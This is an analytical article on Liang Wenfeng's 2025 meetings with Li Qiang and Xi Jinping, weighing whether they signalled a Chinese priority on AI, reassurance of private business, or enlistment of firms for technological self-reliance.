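# Liang Wenfeng's 2025 meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping, and what analysts read into them

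## What happened at the two meetings?

Liang Wenfeng is the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that builds large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 20 January 2025 he spoke at a consultation that Premier Li Qiang, the head of the government, held on a draft policy report. On 17 February he attended a gathering of private entrepreneurs in Beijing, where Xi Jinping, the head of the Communist Party and the country's president, gave a speech.

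Few people outside the AI industry had heard of Liang before that winter. Born in Guangdong province in 1985, he studied engineering at Zhejiang University and made his money in quantitative finance, which uses computer models to pick trades. He co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015, and by the end of 2021 its portfolio had passed 100 billion yuan (about $13.8 billion), according to Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would put resources into artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outdoes people at most economically valuable work, and DeepSeek followed a month later. Liang hired mainly graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities and released the company's models for anyone to use and modify. He gave two interviews, in 2023 and 2024, both to the same Chinese business outlet, and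 otherwise avoided publicity. DeepSeek then released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It performed about as well as o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released in full a month earlier.

Both of Liang's meetings were symposiums. A symposium (*zuotanhui*) is a staged meeting at which a Chinese leader hears prepared remarks from invited guests and then speaks. State media afterwards release a readout, the official summary, which is usually the only record at the time. Readouts are short and formulaic, so analysts put a good deal of weight on who came and who spoke, and in Liang's case they have arrived at three readings:

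- On the priority reading, Liang's invitations showed that Beijing had given new priority to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the work of building them. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* came close to this view soon after the January meeting, calling the invitation "political recognition" of the company's critical place in Chinese AI.
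- On the reassurance reading, Beijing held the meetings, and above all Xi's, to restore the confidence of private business. Gordon (2025), in *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma*, reported that analysts saw the February symposium as a "symbolic" end to the government's crackdown on technology companies.
- On the enlistment reading, Beijing was calling on private technology firms in general, AI firms among them, to serve technological self-reliance, its aim of not depending on foreign and above all American technology. Wang and Ottinger, in *Xi's Hard Tech Avengers*, leaned this way when they took the presence of the Party's chief ideologue as a sign that private innovation would count as part of national strategy.

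RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, describes the February meeting both as an effort to make entrepreneurs more willing to invest and as a display of private firms leading in semiconductors, AI, new energy and robotics.

### The premier's consultation, 20 January

The January meeting was part of a yearly routine. Each March the premier delivers the Government Work Report, a statement of results and plans, to the legislature, and in the weeks before, he asks selected people what they think of a draft. The previous premier, Li Keqiang, heard from economists and entrepreneurs on 15 January 2020, according to China's State Council. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs symposium to solicit opinions on draft gov't work report* (2026) describes Li Qiang holding the same kind of session on 19 January 2026, which also covered the draft of a new five-year plan.

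Li Qiang held another session on the same draft in the week of the one Liang attended. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs symposium on draft govt work report* (2025) reported that on 21 January 2025 he took comments from China's non-Communist parties, which accept the Communist Party's leadership, and from the national business federation. The draft also went to regions and government departments.

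Nine people, including Liang, spoke on 20 January, according to a list that Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated from the evening news on CCTV, the state broadcaster. The first was Zhang Hui, whose post differs between published lists. Ren Shaobo was the Party secretary of Zhejiang University, where Liang had studied. Liu Jun came from the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, Du Bin from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, and Chen Hongyan, a specialist in preserving old books, from the National Library. Wei Hongxing, the chairman of the manufacturer AUBO Robotics, and Chen Xuedong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, both worked in robotics. Zou Jingyuan is an Olympic gymnast. Geopolitechs notes that Liang was the only person at the table who represented a developer of large language models.

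The guests came from a range of professions because the premier is supposed to hear from education, science, culture, health and sport as well as business. That leaves only a few places for companies, which makes Liang's invitation significant. The AI industry had also been represented the year before, when Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, which built China's first rival to ChatGPT, spoke at the equivalent meeting. In 2025, the place went to a start-up less than two years old rather than to one of the country's internet giants.

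Chinese viewers saw Liang on the news that night, much younger than most of the people around him. ChinaTalk quotes one reporter who wrote that at first glance he could pass for a student representative. Xinhua's English report, *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), lists the guests' sectors but names none of the guests. Most of the text covers Li's remarks, largely on the economy.

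### Xi's symposium, 17 February

The February meeting, on the private sector, had a different host and a narrower guest list than the first, and no document was up for comment. Xi gave the main speech, and Wang Huning presided. Wang Huning is a member of the Politburo Standing Committee (the seven men at the top of the Party) and the ideologue Wang and Ottinger had in mind. Li Qiang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang also attended.

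Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025) names six entrepreneurs who spoke before Xi did:

| Speaker | Company | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Ren Zhengfei | Huawei | Telecommunications equipment |
| Wang Chuanfu | BYD | Electric cars |
| Liu Yonghao | New Hope | Animal feed and farming |
| Yu Renrong | Will Semiconductor | Chips |
| Wang Xingxing | Unitree Robotics | Robots |
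| Lei Jun | Xiaomi | Smartphones |

Neither Liang nor Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce group Alibaba, is on the list. Ma had largely withdrawn from public life in late 2020, after he criticised regulators and officials halted the stock-market listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate. Other state media show that both men attended. Guo (2025), in *Who are the tech giants attending symposium with President Xi?*, identified them in video from China Media Group, the parent of CCTV. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, found Liang's name in a post by Yuyuantantian, a social-media account run by the same group. Liang's attendance is therefore not in doubt, and official outlets publicised it. But he had no listed part in the proceedings, whereas four weeks earlier he had been one of nine speakers. This fits poorly with the priority reading, because he had the smaller role at the more important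 meeting.

The Edge Malaysia's *Xi voices support for Jack Ma, China private sector chiefs* reports that Xi shook hands with Ren Zhengfei, Wang Xingxing and Jack Ma. It does not list Liang among them, but this is only weak evidence that Xi did not greet him.

Xi had held a similar meeting on 1 November 2018, when he presided over a symposium on private enterprises in the Great Hall of the People. Ten entrepreneurs spoke in front of more than 50 guests (Guiyang Daily, 2025). Business owners were frightened that autumn. A trade war with the United States was under way, and a widely read article had argued that the private economy had finished its job of helping the state sector and should gradually withdraw. Xi called this argument completely wrong. He told the entrepreneurs that they were "our own people", a phrase that circulated widely afterwards, according to Geopolitechs' *China's President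 Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*.

Xi chaired another symposium on 21 July 2020. Most reports still treat the 2025 meeting as the first of its kind since 2018, because the 2020 one was for entrepreneurs of every sort. Its seven speakers included managers of state-owned companies and foreign investors as well as private business people. BBC Chinese (2025) counted three similar meetings after 2018, none of which was titled a private enterprise symposium. Calling the 2025 meeting the first since 2018 is therefore correct about the title, but misleading if it implies that Xi had not met business leaders for six years.

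Precedent favours the view that Xi's 2025 meeting was meant to reassure business. He had also met entrepreneurs in 2018 and 2020, when business was anxious. Companies had similar reasons to worry in early 2025, with new American tariffs and an economy that had not fully recovered from the pandemic. According to Reuters' *China's Xi holds rare meet with business leaders amid US tech rivalry* (2025), the event was meant to lift sentiment. On the same day, the Supreme People's Court published six model cases on protecting companies' reputations, and the leaders of the legislature put a draft law on promoting the private economy on the agenda for the following week.

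According to China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise*, confidence had been poor since the 2021 crackdowns on technology companies and private tutoring, but DeepSeek's emergence changed the mood, and Chinese shares in Hong Kong rallied from January. On this view, Xi hoped to build on a run of good news from private business. Liang's company was the best of that news, which would have been reason enough to invite him even without any new AI policy.

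### The order of events

The dates bear on what each invitation can show.

- **20 January, around noon:** DeepSeek releases R1.
- **20 January, afternoon:** Liang speaks at Li Qiang's symposium.
- **By 27 January:** DeepSeek's app is the top free iPhone app in both the United States and China, ahead of ChatGPT. Technology shares fall around the world.
- **17 February, morning:** Liang attends Xi's symposium.

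Liang met the premier a few hours after R1 was released. Whoever drew up the guest list must have chosen him earlier, for what DeepSeek had already done. It had set off a price war among Chinese AI companies in 2024, and that December it had released V3, a strong model that was cheap to train. The official may also have known that R1 was coming, but cannot have known how the rest of the world would react. Business Recorder took the January invitation as recognition of DeepSeek's part in potentially upending the global AI order, but almost all of that disruption came after the meeting.

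This slightly supports the priority reading, because somebody in the premier's office was paying attention to DeepSeek before it was famous. It also makes the invitation less dramatic, since the leadership was filling one of nine places at an annual consultation, not responding to a triumph over American rivals. DeepSeek was famous by 17 February. *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao, 2025) had described the stir in Silicon Valley to the state broadcaster's international audience three weeks earlier, and a meeting of China's best-known private entrepreneurs would have looked odd without Liang.

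### What remains unpublished

The largest gap is what Liang told Li Qiang. According to the January readout, the nine guests gave speeches in which they praised the past year's achievements and "shared their insights on addressing current development challenges". The readout does not attribute any remarks to individual guests. It is unknown whether Liang asked for chips or money, or commented on the draft report at all. DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked for an interview with him later that month.

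Liang's statements on other occasions are weak evidence of what he told Premier Li Qiang in January 2025, because his emphasis seems to have changed over time. In July 2024 he told an interviewer that the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality. Two years later, Yicai's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quoted minutes of an investor meeting in which he attributed every difference between the two countries' AI to computing power. Neither Liang nor the company had confirmed the minutes.

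The February record is similarly thin. The readout names the six speakers, but state media reported nothing of what they proposed, as Wenxuecity (2025), an overseas Chinese-language news site, pointed out. A week after the meeting, *What did China's leading tech executives discuss in meeting with President Xi* (Diep, 2025) reported that executives had told Xi they were less worried than before about shortages of semiconductors and the lack of Chinese operating systems. Liang was not a listed speaker, so even a full transcript of the speeches might contain nothing from him.

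Xinhua did not publish a complete guest list for the February meeting, and neither readout explains how the organisers chose the guests. According to Gordon, Chinese commentators used the photographs and video to work out who was invited, and some drew up seating charts to see which companies were most in favour.

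## What do the guest lists and seating show?

Because the readouts reveal little, analysts study the seating as well as the names. A Reuters analysis in the Taipei Times treats an executive's seat as a guide to the company's standing. A Reuters report in the Shepparton News describes investors scrambling to study the first state media pictures of Xi's symposium, which showed the executives from behind, in rows.

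Inferring official priorities from guest lists has clear weaknesses. Analysts have to guess whether a guest was invited because of his industry, home province, fame or official post. People also miss meetings for ordinary reasons. And a list means little unless it is compared with earlier ones, because Liang's presence is evidence of a new priority only if people like him had not attended before.

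### The premier's AI guests, 2024 to 2026

The official Chinese readout of the 23 January 2024 consultation, printed in Science and Technology Daily (2024), confirms ChinaTalk's report that Robin Li of Baidu attended. It lists him second of eight speakers, under his Chinese name, Li Yanhong. Liang attended in 2025, and Yan Junjie, chief executive of the AI company MiniMax, attended in 2026. MiniMax, founded in early 2022, had just listed its shares in Hong Kong and was worth nearly HK$120 billion ($15.4 billion).

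Zhang's Yicai report, *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan at Symposium*, calls Yan only the second guest from an AI company, after Liang. That is wrong if Baidu counts as an AI company. Zhang may have meant companies that do little besides AI, whereas Baidu began as a search engine. Or Zhang may have missed Baidu's Robin Li, which would be easy for someone relying on English coverage, because Xinhua's *Chinese premier solicits opinions on draft gov't work report* (2024) names none of the guests.

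The priority reading depends partly on whether Baidu counts as an AI company. If it does, the head of an AI company has spoken at every January consultation of this kind that Li Qiang has held since becoming premier in March 2023, and Liang's invitation continued that pattern. If it doesn't, Liang was the first. Baidu should probably count, because it had spent much of 2023 promoting its answer to ChatGPT, which is the most likely reason Robin Li was chosen over the head of another internet company.

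The type of company did change in 2025, from an internet giant to a small developer whose whole business was models, and the premier's office chose the same type again a year later. This somewhat supports the priority reading, since it suggests that officials had begun to follow the leading AI companies and not just the famous ones. But there were only three meetings, and the office may simply invite whichever AI company is doing best that winter.

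AI's share of the participants did not grow much either. In 2025, ChinaTalk noted, robotics was the only other industry to get special attention, and it had two guests while AI had only Liang. In 2026 Yan was among nine speakers who included the chairman of the state electricity grid, a securities firm's chief economist, a hospital director, a choreographer and a badminton champion. Another speaker, Yu Xiaohui, also had a connection with AI, as head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank attached to the industry ministry. The ministry had made the academy the secretariat of a new committee on AI standards.

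Standing within the Chinese industry seems to have been enough to get an invitation. R1's worldwide reception came too late to explain Liang's, and Robin Li in 2024 and Yan in 2026 were invited without any comparable shock to world markets.

Liang's invitation shows that officials had noticed DeepSeek, but not necessarily that they favoured it. ChinaTalk expected official attention to bring the company closer scrutiny as well as easier access to investment and government contracts.

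### The 31 entrepreneurs in February

RIETI counted 31 private entrepreneurs at Xi's symposium and sorted them by industry, region and age. Many had founded what it calls hard tech companies, which work on AI or make products such as chips, batteries and robots, rather than running shopping or delivery apps. Five of the six speakers came from hardware and advanced manufacturing. None led a company whose main product was an AI model, although one of their companies, Huawei, designs AI chips.

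The rest of the room was more mixed than the headlines suggested. Wang and Ottinger profiled some of the less famous guests:

- Xu Guanju's Transfar Group began in 1986 as a workshop making liquid soap and now sells chemicals and runs logistics.
- Peng Fan's company, KOCEL, casts heavy machine parts and made turbine blades for the Three Gorges Dam.
- Leng Youbin runs Feihe, the country's leading maker of infant formula.
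- Jiang Bin's Goertek is one of the main manufacturers of Apple's AirPods.
- Qi Xiangdong sells cybersecurity to government agencies and often warns about the risks of AI.

RIETI attributes the presence of food and cybersecurity companies to Beijing's concern for national security. That explanation suits the dairy and pig-farming companies, because China wants to feed itself, and it is consistent with the enlistment reading. It suits Goertek less well, because critics have faulted the company for depending on foreign customers, and in 2024 it announced a $280 million investment in Vietnam.

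Some guests may have been invited more for their official posts than for their industries. Of the eight business guests whom Wang and Ottinger profile, six had served in the national legislature, in its advisory body or as delegates to a Party congress, and three of those six had been vice-chairmen of the national business federation. The other two were Wang Xingxing of Unitree and the chip maker Yu Renrong. If the organisers wanted recognised representatives of private business, they would naturally have invited people like these six, whatever their companies made. This fits the reassurance reading, as does the choice of Liu Yonghao as a speaker, since he had previously spoken publicly against the detention of business people.

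RIETI found six companies from Zhejiang province, five of them in its capital, Hangzhou, and five from Guangdong, four of them in Shenzhen. Beijing was the other main source. Hangzhou, which has a reputation for start-ups and is home to DeepSeek, Unitree and Alibaba, supplied about a sixth of the guests. Xi ran Zhejiang's Party organisation in the 2000s, so he may simply know its businesses well. Five of the 31 guests, including Liang, were born after 1980, and only Wang Xingxing was born in the 1990s. RIETI takes this as a sign that officials have high hopes for start-ups, though the other 26 guests were 45 or older.

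Set against the guest list of 2018, the February one looks less like a turn towards AI.

| | 1 November 2018 | 17 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneurs | 52 | 31 |
| Speakers | Ten, mostly from small and medium-sized companies | Six, nearly all heads of large or famous companies |
| Front row | Few familiar names; companies such as Neusoft (software) and Wanxiang (car parts) | Huawei, BYD, Alibaba, Tencent |
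| A founder from the AI industry | Sean Tang, SenseTime | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek |

The figure of 52 comes from a full list that Orange Wang described in the South China Morning Post article *The guest list giving a glimpse of Xi Jinping's thinking about China's economic future*. The 2018 speakers were relatively unknown, and most of them ran small or medium-sized firms, according to *Aid to private businesses pledged* (An, 2018). Yicai Global named some of the technology guests, including Robin Li and the founder of the drone maker DJI, as well as Tang, whose company made its name in facial recognition. Xi therefore had an AI founder in the audience more than six years before Liang attended. RIETI connects the absence of property developers in 2025 with the collapse of the housing market, but this sign was not new either. Orange Wang's article had already concluded in 2018 that Xi preferred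 high-tech firms and manufacturers to developers.

The larger change was in who spoke and who sat in front. In 2018 Xi listened to the owners of ordinary companies, as one would expect if he was trying to calm such people. In 2025 he listened mostly to the heads of companies that had done well despite American pressure. This suggests that the 2025 meeting was meant more to enlist companies than to reassure them, although the presence of Jack Ma and Tencent's Pony Ma, two of the main targets of the earlier crackdown, is evidence for reassurance.

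### Where Liang sat

Ren Zhengfei of Huawei sat directly opposite Xi. Lee reports in *Xi Jinping's seating plans signal who has Beijing's favor* that Wang Chuanfu of BYD and Liu Yonghao sat on either side of Ren, and that Yu Renrong and Liang also had prominent seats. Lee thought Yu's and Liang's seats reflected Beijing's greater attention to AI, semiconductors and home-grown technology.

The organisers may have seated the first speakers near the middle, which would explain part of this arrangement. Apart from Liang, the people Lee places in the best seats were the first four speakers in Xinhua's Chinese readout, *习近平在民营企业座谈会上强调*. That cannot explain a good seat for Liang, who was not scheduled to speak. If Lee is right about where he sat, Liang's seat is the best evidence for the priority reading in the February record, and it partly offsets the fact that he did not speak. His exact position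 is uncertain, though. The Taipei Times analysis puts Jack Ma and Pony Ma in the front row and Wang Xing, the founder of the delivery company Meituan, in the second, but mentions Liang only as a notable face.

Observers drew different conclusions from the seating of Alibaba's Jack Ma and Tencent's Pony Ma. Many took Jack Ma's presence in the front row, and his handshake with Xi, as his rehabilitation. Lee noticed that Alibaba and Tencent were some way from the centre and concluded that the internet giants' era of expansion was over. Both descriptions of the seating can be accurate, but they don't establish what the person who drew up the plan intended.

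The officials' attendance is just as hard to interpret. The presence of Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier, might suggest that the meeting was about technology, because he directs the Party commission that coordinates science and technology. But he also attended Li Qiang's consultation in January 2024, so he may attend such events because of his rank. Wang and Ottinger also identify the propaganda chief and the head of the department that manages the Party's relations with business people and other outside elites. They took the propaganda chief's invitation as a sign that such events are more about messaging than substance.

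### The missing founders

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the founders of Baidu and ByteDance were among those who did not attend. Baidu's shares fell more than 8%, the largest drop of any stock in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index, after no senior Baidu executive could be spotted in pictures of the meeting. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Xi Emphasizes Private Sector's Role in Rare Meeting with Business Titans* (2025) puts Baidu's fall at 7%, or $2.4 billion of market value, and that of the online retailer JD.com, whose founder was also absent, at 3.6%.

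These share prices reflect investors' fears and are poor evidence of Beijing's intentions. According to the same digest, Alibaba's shares closed 1.5% lower that day even though Jack Ma attended. Tencent's rose by nearly 4%, but Tencent was also about to add DeepSeek's model to WeChat, its messaging app, which gave investors a separate reason to buy.

The absences count against the priority reading. Both companies were prominent in AI, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, ran one of the country's most popular chatbots. A leader who wanted to gather the builders of frontier AI would have started with companies like these. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei also develop large models, so the field had more than one representative, but there were many other reasons to invite their founders.

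However, nobody has established that Beijing left the two men out on purpose. Neither company responded to Reuters that day. ByteDance was under pressure to sell TikTok's American business, so a public appearance before Xi might have suited neither the company nor Beijing. Robin Li had attended Xi's symposium in 2018 and the premier's consultation in 2024, but he missed both 2025 meetings, which Liang attended. DeepSeek seems to have taken the place that Baidu used to fill. That would be a change of favourite within AI, and it need not mean that AI as a whole ranks higher.

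### What analysts concluded from the line-up

RIETI comes closest to the priority reading. It says Liang's attendance shows that the government has made AI a core part of national strategy and wants to compete internationally in it. But RIETI draws a similar lesson from each of the six guests it singles out. It interprets the presence of the founder of the battery maker CATL as a strategic emphasis on new energy, Wang Xingxing's as support for young entrepreneurs, and Ren's as support for high-tech industry. If every guest is evidence of a priority, AI was one of several, and the guest list doesn't show whether it had moved up.

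The analysts Reuters interviewed leaned towards the enlistment reading. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute thought the line-up showed that Xi mainly wanted private companies to support technological self-reliance and secure supply chains. This is almost exactly the enlistment reading, and it gives AI no special place. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said the guests represented the cutting-edge technology that Beijing wants to drive new growth. His view is more compatible with the priority reading, since frontier AI is plainly cutting-edge, but he was speaking of the group and not of Liang. Yuyuantantian, the state-media account that confirmed Liang's attendance, grouped the guests in much the same way. The Standard reports that the account's post placed him among the leaders of companies in intelligent manufacturing, digital technology, green energy and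 other strategically important industries.

Alfredo Montufar-Helu, who headed the China centre of The Conference Board, a business research group, thought the leadership still preferred a state-centred economy but had reluctantly accepted that private technology companies contributed more to growth than it had believed. He thought it meant to use them to escape American export controls. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics similarly said the government has no choice but to support these companies because it needs them for its rivalry with the United States. Both accounts describe Beijing as enlisting private companies, but they also explain why it would reassure them, since it could hardly ask for help from people it was still punishing.

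Larry Hu, chief China economist at the investment bank Macquarie, most plainly stated the view that the meeting was meant to reassure business. Gordon quotes a note to clients in which Hu wrote that Beijing was becoming more pro-business as a second trade war approached. Hu's argument depends on the state of the economy and Xi's decision to call the meeting, so it would hold even if Liang had not attended.

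## What did Li and Xi say, and did they mention AI?

In the official accounts of the two meetings, neither leader mentions AI. Li Qiang spoke about the economy as a whole, and Xi about private business as a whole. This is only weak evidence against the priority reading, because Xi did not name any other technology either.

### Li's remarks in January

Li's published remarks are mostly about keeping the economy growing. According to Geopolitechs's translation of the television readout, he wanted a more proactive fiscal policy (in practice, more government borrowing and spending) and a "moderately loose" monetary policy (easier credit). He called for reform and greater openness to invigorate businesses of every kind. He said innovation should supply new sources of growth, and the government should do more to raise people's incomes and lighten their burdens.

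Li's remark about innovation is the closest he came to mentioning Liang's work. It would apply to AI, but also to the work of the two robotics guests. Li did not single out private companies, so his remarks also give little support to the reassurance reading. In Xinhua's English version, he ends by asking all the guests, including the gymnast and the librarian, to work hard in their own fields, report on public opinion and suggest policies.

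Li may have said more than this. The readout summarizes a whole afternoon in a few paragraphs, and the officials who wrote it could easily have left out any discussion he had with Liang about AI.

### Xi's speech in February

For six months, Xinhua's readout was the only official record of Xi's speech. Qiushi, the journal of the Party's Central Committee, then printed a much fuller version in its issue of 16 August 2025 (Xinhua, *Xi's article on promoting healthy, high-quality development of private sector*, 2025). The full English translation in Pekingnology's *Xi's speech to private entrepreneurs in Feb 2025 now available* (2025) contains neither "AI" nor "DeepSeek". In the Chinese text, which Beijing Normal University (2025) reprinted, Xi does not name any company or use *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for AI.

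Xi started by promising that policy towards private firms would not change. He said the Party would keep developing the state sector and encouraging the private one, as the constitution requires. He then gave figures for what private business contributes, including more than half of tax revenue and over 80% of urban jobs.

Xi admitted that private firms had problems. New technology was hurting some traditional companies, some technology firms and exporters were struggling, and other firms had expanded recklessly into businesses they did not understand. Some local governments had been slow to carry out helpful policies, and there were still "discordant voices" in society about the private economy. But he described these problems as local, temporary and solvable, and said they came from economic change rather than the system itself.

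The middle of the speech is the most practical part. Xi told officials to do the following:

- **Market access:** publish a new "negative list" of restricted industries, and let private companies into everything that is not on it.
- **Unpaid bills:** pay what government bodies and state-owned companies owe to private firms, using newly issued local government bonds among other means.
- **Fines and inspections:** stop arbitrary fees, fines, inspections and seizures, and stop local authorities from pursuing companies in other regions for profit.

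Xi ended by saying that, in return, entrepreneurs should love their country, be grateful for the Party's policies, stick to their main business and obey the law. He said they should also groom successors, treat their workers well, give to charity and step forward when the country needs them.

The passage most useful to a company like DeepSeek comes under market access, where Xi told officials to "support capable private enterprises to lead national key scientific and technological tasks". He also wanted private firms to have more access to the state's major research facilities. Leading such tasks could bring an AI developer money and standing. Access to the facilities is probably worth less. *Large-scale research infrastructure empowers high-quality development of private enterprises* (Zhang Lingling et al., 2025) gives the examples of a neutron source and a synchrotron, which are machines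 for studying the structure of matter, whereas a developer of language models mainly needs computing power.

Xinhua's February readout omits this passage, so the analysts who wrote about the meeting that month had not seen it. The passage is some of the best evidence for the enlistment reading, because in it Xi was inviting private companies into research that the state directs. But it is only one sentence of a long speech, and the usual slogan for technological self-reliance (*keji zili ziqiang*) does not appear in the printed text. The nearest phrase is a call for companies to strengthen "independent innovation".

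### How much the silence proves

In December 2024, Xi told the Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting at which the leadership sets economic policy, that China had made important progress in integrated circuits, AI and quantum technology. Qiushi printed that speech eleven days after the symposium. Since Xi was willing to mention AI in a speech about the economy, he would probably have mentioned it at the symposium if he had gathered the entrepreneurs to announce a push on frontier AI.

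He did discuss late payment, expensive loans and predatory inspectors, which also fits the reassurance reading better. Ordinary private companies complain about these problems, but DeepSeek got its money from a hedge fund and had little obvious need for help with any of them.

But Xi also did not mention chips, robots, batteries or electric cars, although people who make them were sitting in front of him, so his silence on AI does not show that it mattered less to him than those industries did. Listing technologies was natural in December, when he was reviewing the year's achievements. In February he was addressing private businesses from dairy farming to cybersecurity, and a list of technologies would have left most of them out.

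The printed text is also incomplete. Qiushi's editors call it the "main part" of the speech, and they had half a year to decide what to include. The February readout had already left out the passage on research, the line about gratitude and the reference to discordant voices, so a remark about AI could have been cut too. It is harder to see why, since a state-media account had publicised Liang's attendance. Officials may have wanted to avoid more American restrictions on DeepSeek, but neither version of the speech contains evidence of that.

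Even less has been published about what the guests said. The reassuring remarks about chips and operating systems that Diep reported came from a summary of the six speeches in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, on 21 February. Ren Zhengfei made the remarks, according to a Reuters report carried by WHBL, an American radio station.

Trivium China's *Huawei founder says China tech sector in danger* (2025) describes apparent leaks of the speeches on Chinese social media, in which Ren is gloomier than in the official summary. He calls the next five years a "window of life and death" for Chinese technology. Nobody has confirmed that the leak is genuine, but if it is, the official summary left out his most alarming words. Both versions concern dependence on foreign technology, which fits the enlistment reading. Neither is evidence of Liang's views, since he did not speak.

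Xi's silence on AI is a good argument against the idea that he used the speech to announce a new AI policy. It is a much weaker argument against the idea that officials chose Liang because of AI, since they can choose an audience carefully even for a general speech, and the invitation itself honoured an AI founder. The guest list is better evidence than the speech of why they chose him.

### Why business needed reassuring

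Xi had many reasons to reassure private companies in early 2025, including weak demand and the threat of American tariffs to exports. The Government Work Report, as published by Xinhua, put economic growth in 2024 at 5% but the rise in consumer prices at only 0.2%, which is usually a sign that people are not buying enough. On the day of the symposium, Porylo's *President Xi Meets With Tech Leaders* cited a prominent economist who thought China would need strong government spending and easier credit to reach 5% growth again.

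The other reason was the government's own crackdown, which began in 2020 and included tougher antitrust enforcement. RIETI says the crackdown made private firms less dynamic. Jack Ma was the best-known businessman it hurt, so his return mattered more to many business people than anything in the speech.

Bishop (2025), in *Xi convenes private enterprise symposium*, was among those who considered Ma rehabilitated. He took Ma's handshake with Xi as one of the signs, though he also reports that state television showed Xi shaking hands with all the entrepreneurs, including Liang. Bishop called Ma's presence an encouraging signal for private business, but he was not sure what it would mean for Alibaba and was still waiting for more substantial policies. He was also relieved that Xi did not repeat his praise from the 2020 symposium, where he named several patriotic entrepreneurs of the past who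 had ended up "donating" their assets to the state.

Michael Pettis, a finance professor at Peking University, doubted that meetings like this one could achieve much. *What Does Xi's Meeting With Entrepreneurs Mean for the Private Sector?* (Pettis 2025) sets out two explanations for the private sector's troubles. The first is a loss of confidence. The pandemic and the fall in house prices frightened households, which had held as much as 60–70% of their savings in their homes at the peak of the market. They spent less, so companies cut wages and jobs, which frightened households further. If this is the only cause, a strong gesture from the leadership might help to reverse the spiral.

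Pettis thinks much of the cause, and perhaps most of it, is that China has relied for years on investment paid for by high savings. More and more of that investment is unproductive, and households receive too small a share of national income to buy what companies produce. On this view, low confidence is a sensible response to weak demand, not its main cause. In Japan, he notes, people blamed weak consumption on the property crash of 1990, yet consumption growth stayed slow long after the property market had hit bottom. The remedy would be to transfer income to households from businesses or the government, which is politically difficult. Without more government spending to support demand, he expected such meetings to produce little more than "a surge in hopeful articles".

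Zhu Tian, an economist at the China Europe International Business School in Shanghai, was a little more optimistic. He told the Taipei Times that the symposium and a planned law on the private economy would help confidence, but that the effect would last only with more forceful fiscal and monetary stimulus. Li had promised roughly that kind of stimulus in January, although Pettis would ask whether the money was going to households.

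Both economists were judging whether the meeting would work, not what Xi wanted it to do. Pettis supports the view that Xi meant it to reassure, since he describes Beijing as doubling down on measures to raise confidence after earlier ones had failed. He also attributes the rise in Shanghai shares before the meeting largely to excitement about DeepSeek, which supports China Policy's view that Xi hoped to build on good news.

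### The promises of 2018

Xi had made similar promises before. At the 2018 symposium he said that the status of private business had not changed and that neither had the policy of supporting it, according to Xinhua. Entrepreneurs could take a "calming pill" and get on with their work, he told them, in a passage quoted by China Daily's *民营企业座谈会 symposium on private enterprises* (2025). He also promised six sets of measures, which Geopolitechs summarises. All but the tax cuts have a close counterpart in the speech of 2025:

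| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Cut taxes and fees | No tax cuts, but an end to arbitrary fees |
| Money | Make borrowing easier and get late bills paid | The same, with tougher penalties for not paying |
| Competition | Remove barriers to entering markets | The same, through a new negative list |
| Carrying out policy | Make sure that helpful policies reach companies | The same, with better-targeted relief |
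| Officials | Support private firms openly and honestly | Keep relations "cordial" and "clean" |
| Legal safety | Protect entrepreneurs and their property during investigations | Protect lawful rights and curb abusive enforcement |

The government kept some of the 2018 promises. In 2019 it made large tax cuts, including to value-added tax, and it increased lending to smaller companies and pressed state bodies to pay their debts. But two years after the symposium, it halted the listing of Alibaba's affiliate and then began a wider crackdown. Entrepreneurs who had been reassured in 2018 therefore had good reason to be cautious about new assurances in 2025.

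The overlap between the two lists also suggests that many of the original problems remained. Xi more or less conceded this in 2025, when he said that many companies felt they had gained little from the government's relief measures. He also did not rule out another crackdown. He said that the state would protect only lawful interests and that there would be no "extralegal favours". He did not apologise for the earlier campaign or mention it. An official who believed that the campaign had simply enforced the law could repeat every promise in the speech and still support another campaign.

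### The Private Economy Promotion Law

The most concrete follow-up was the Private Economy Promotion Law. The standing committee of China's legislature first considered a draft in late 2024 and took it up again on 24–25 February 2025, a week after the symposium. Bishop expected the full legislature to pass it in March, but the standing committee passed it on 30 April, and it came into force on 20 May.

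This timetable supports the reading that the symposium was meant to reassure private companies. The law was already before the legislature when DeepSeek released R1, so Beijing had begun that effort before it had the model's success to celebrate. The symposium therefore did not produce the law, though it may have sped up its passage.

At a government press conference on 8 May 2025, the vice-minister of justice, Wang Zhenjiang, said private companies had trouble competing fairly, raising money and defending their rights, partly because officials had not carried out existing policies properly. The government hoped that writing those policies into law would make them harder to ignore.

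The law has chapters on fair competition, investment and finance, scientific innovation, business conduct, government services, the protection of rights and legal liability. It gives private companies the same legal status, market opportunities and right to develop as other businesses. Officials must check whether new policies harm fair competition, review them regularly and scrap those that do (Guangming Daily, 2025). Article 2 of the law places all of this work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The state-run newspaper said the law would give private firms a "calming pill", a phrase Xi had used in 2018, but called it only a first step that would depend on enforcement.

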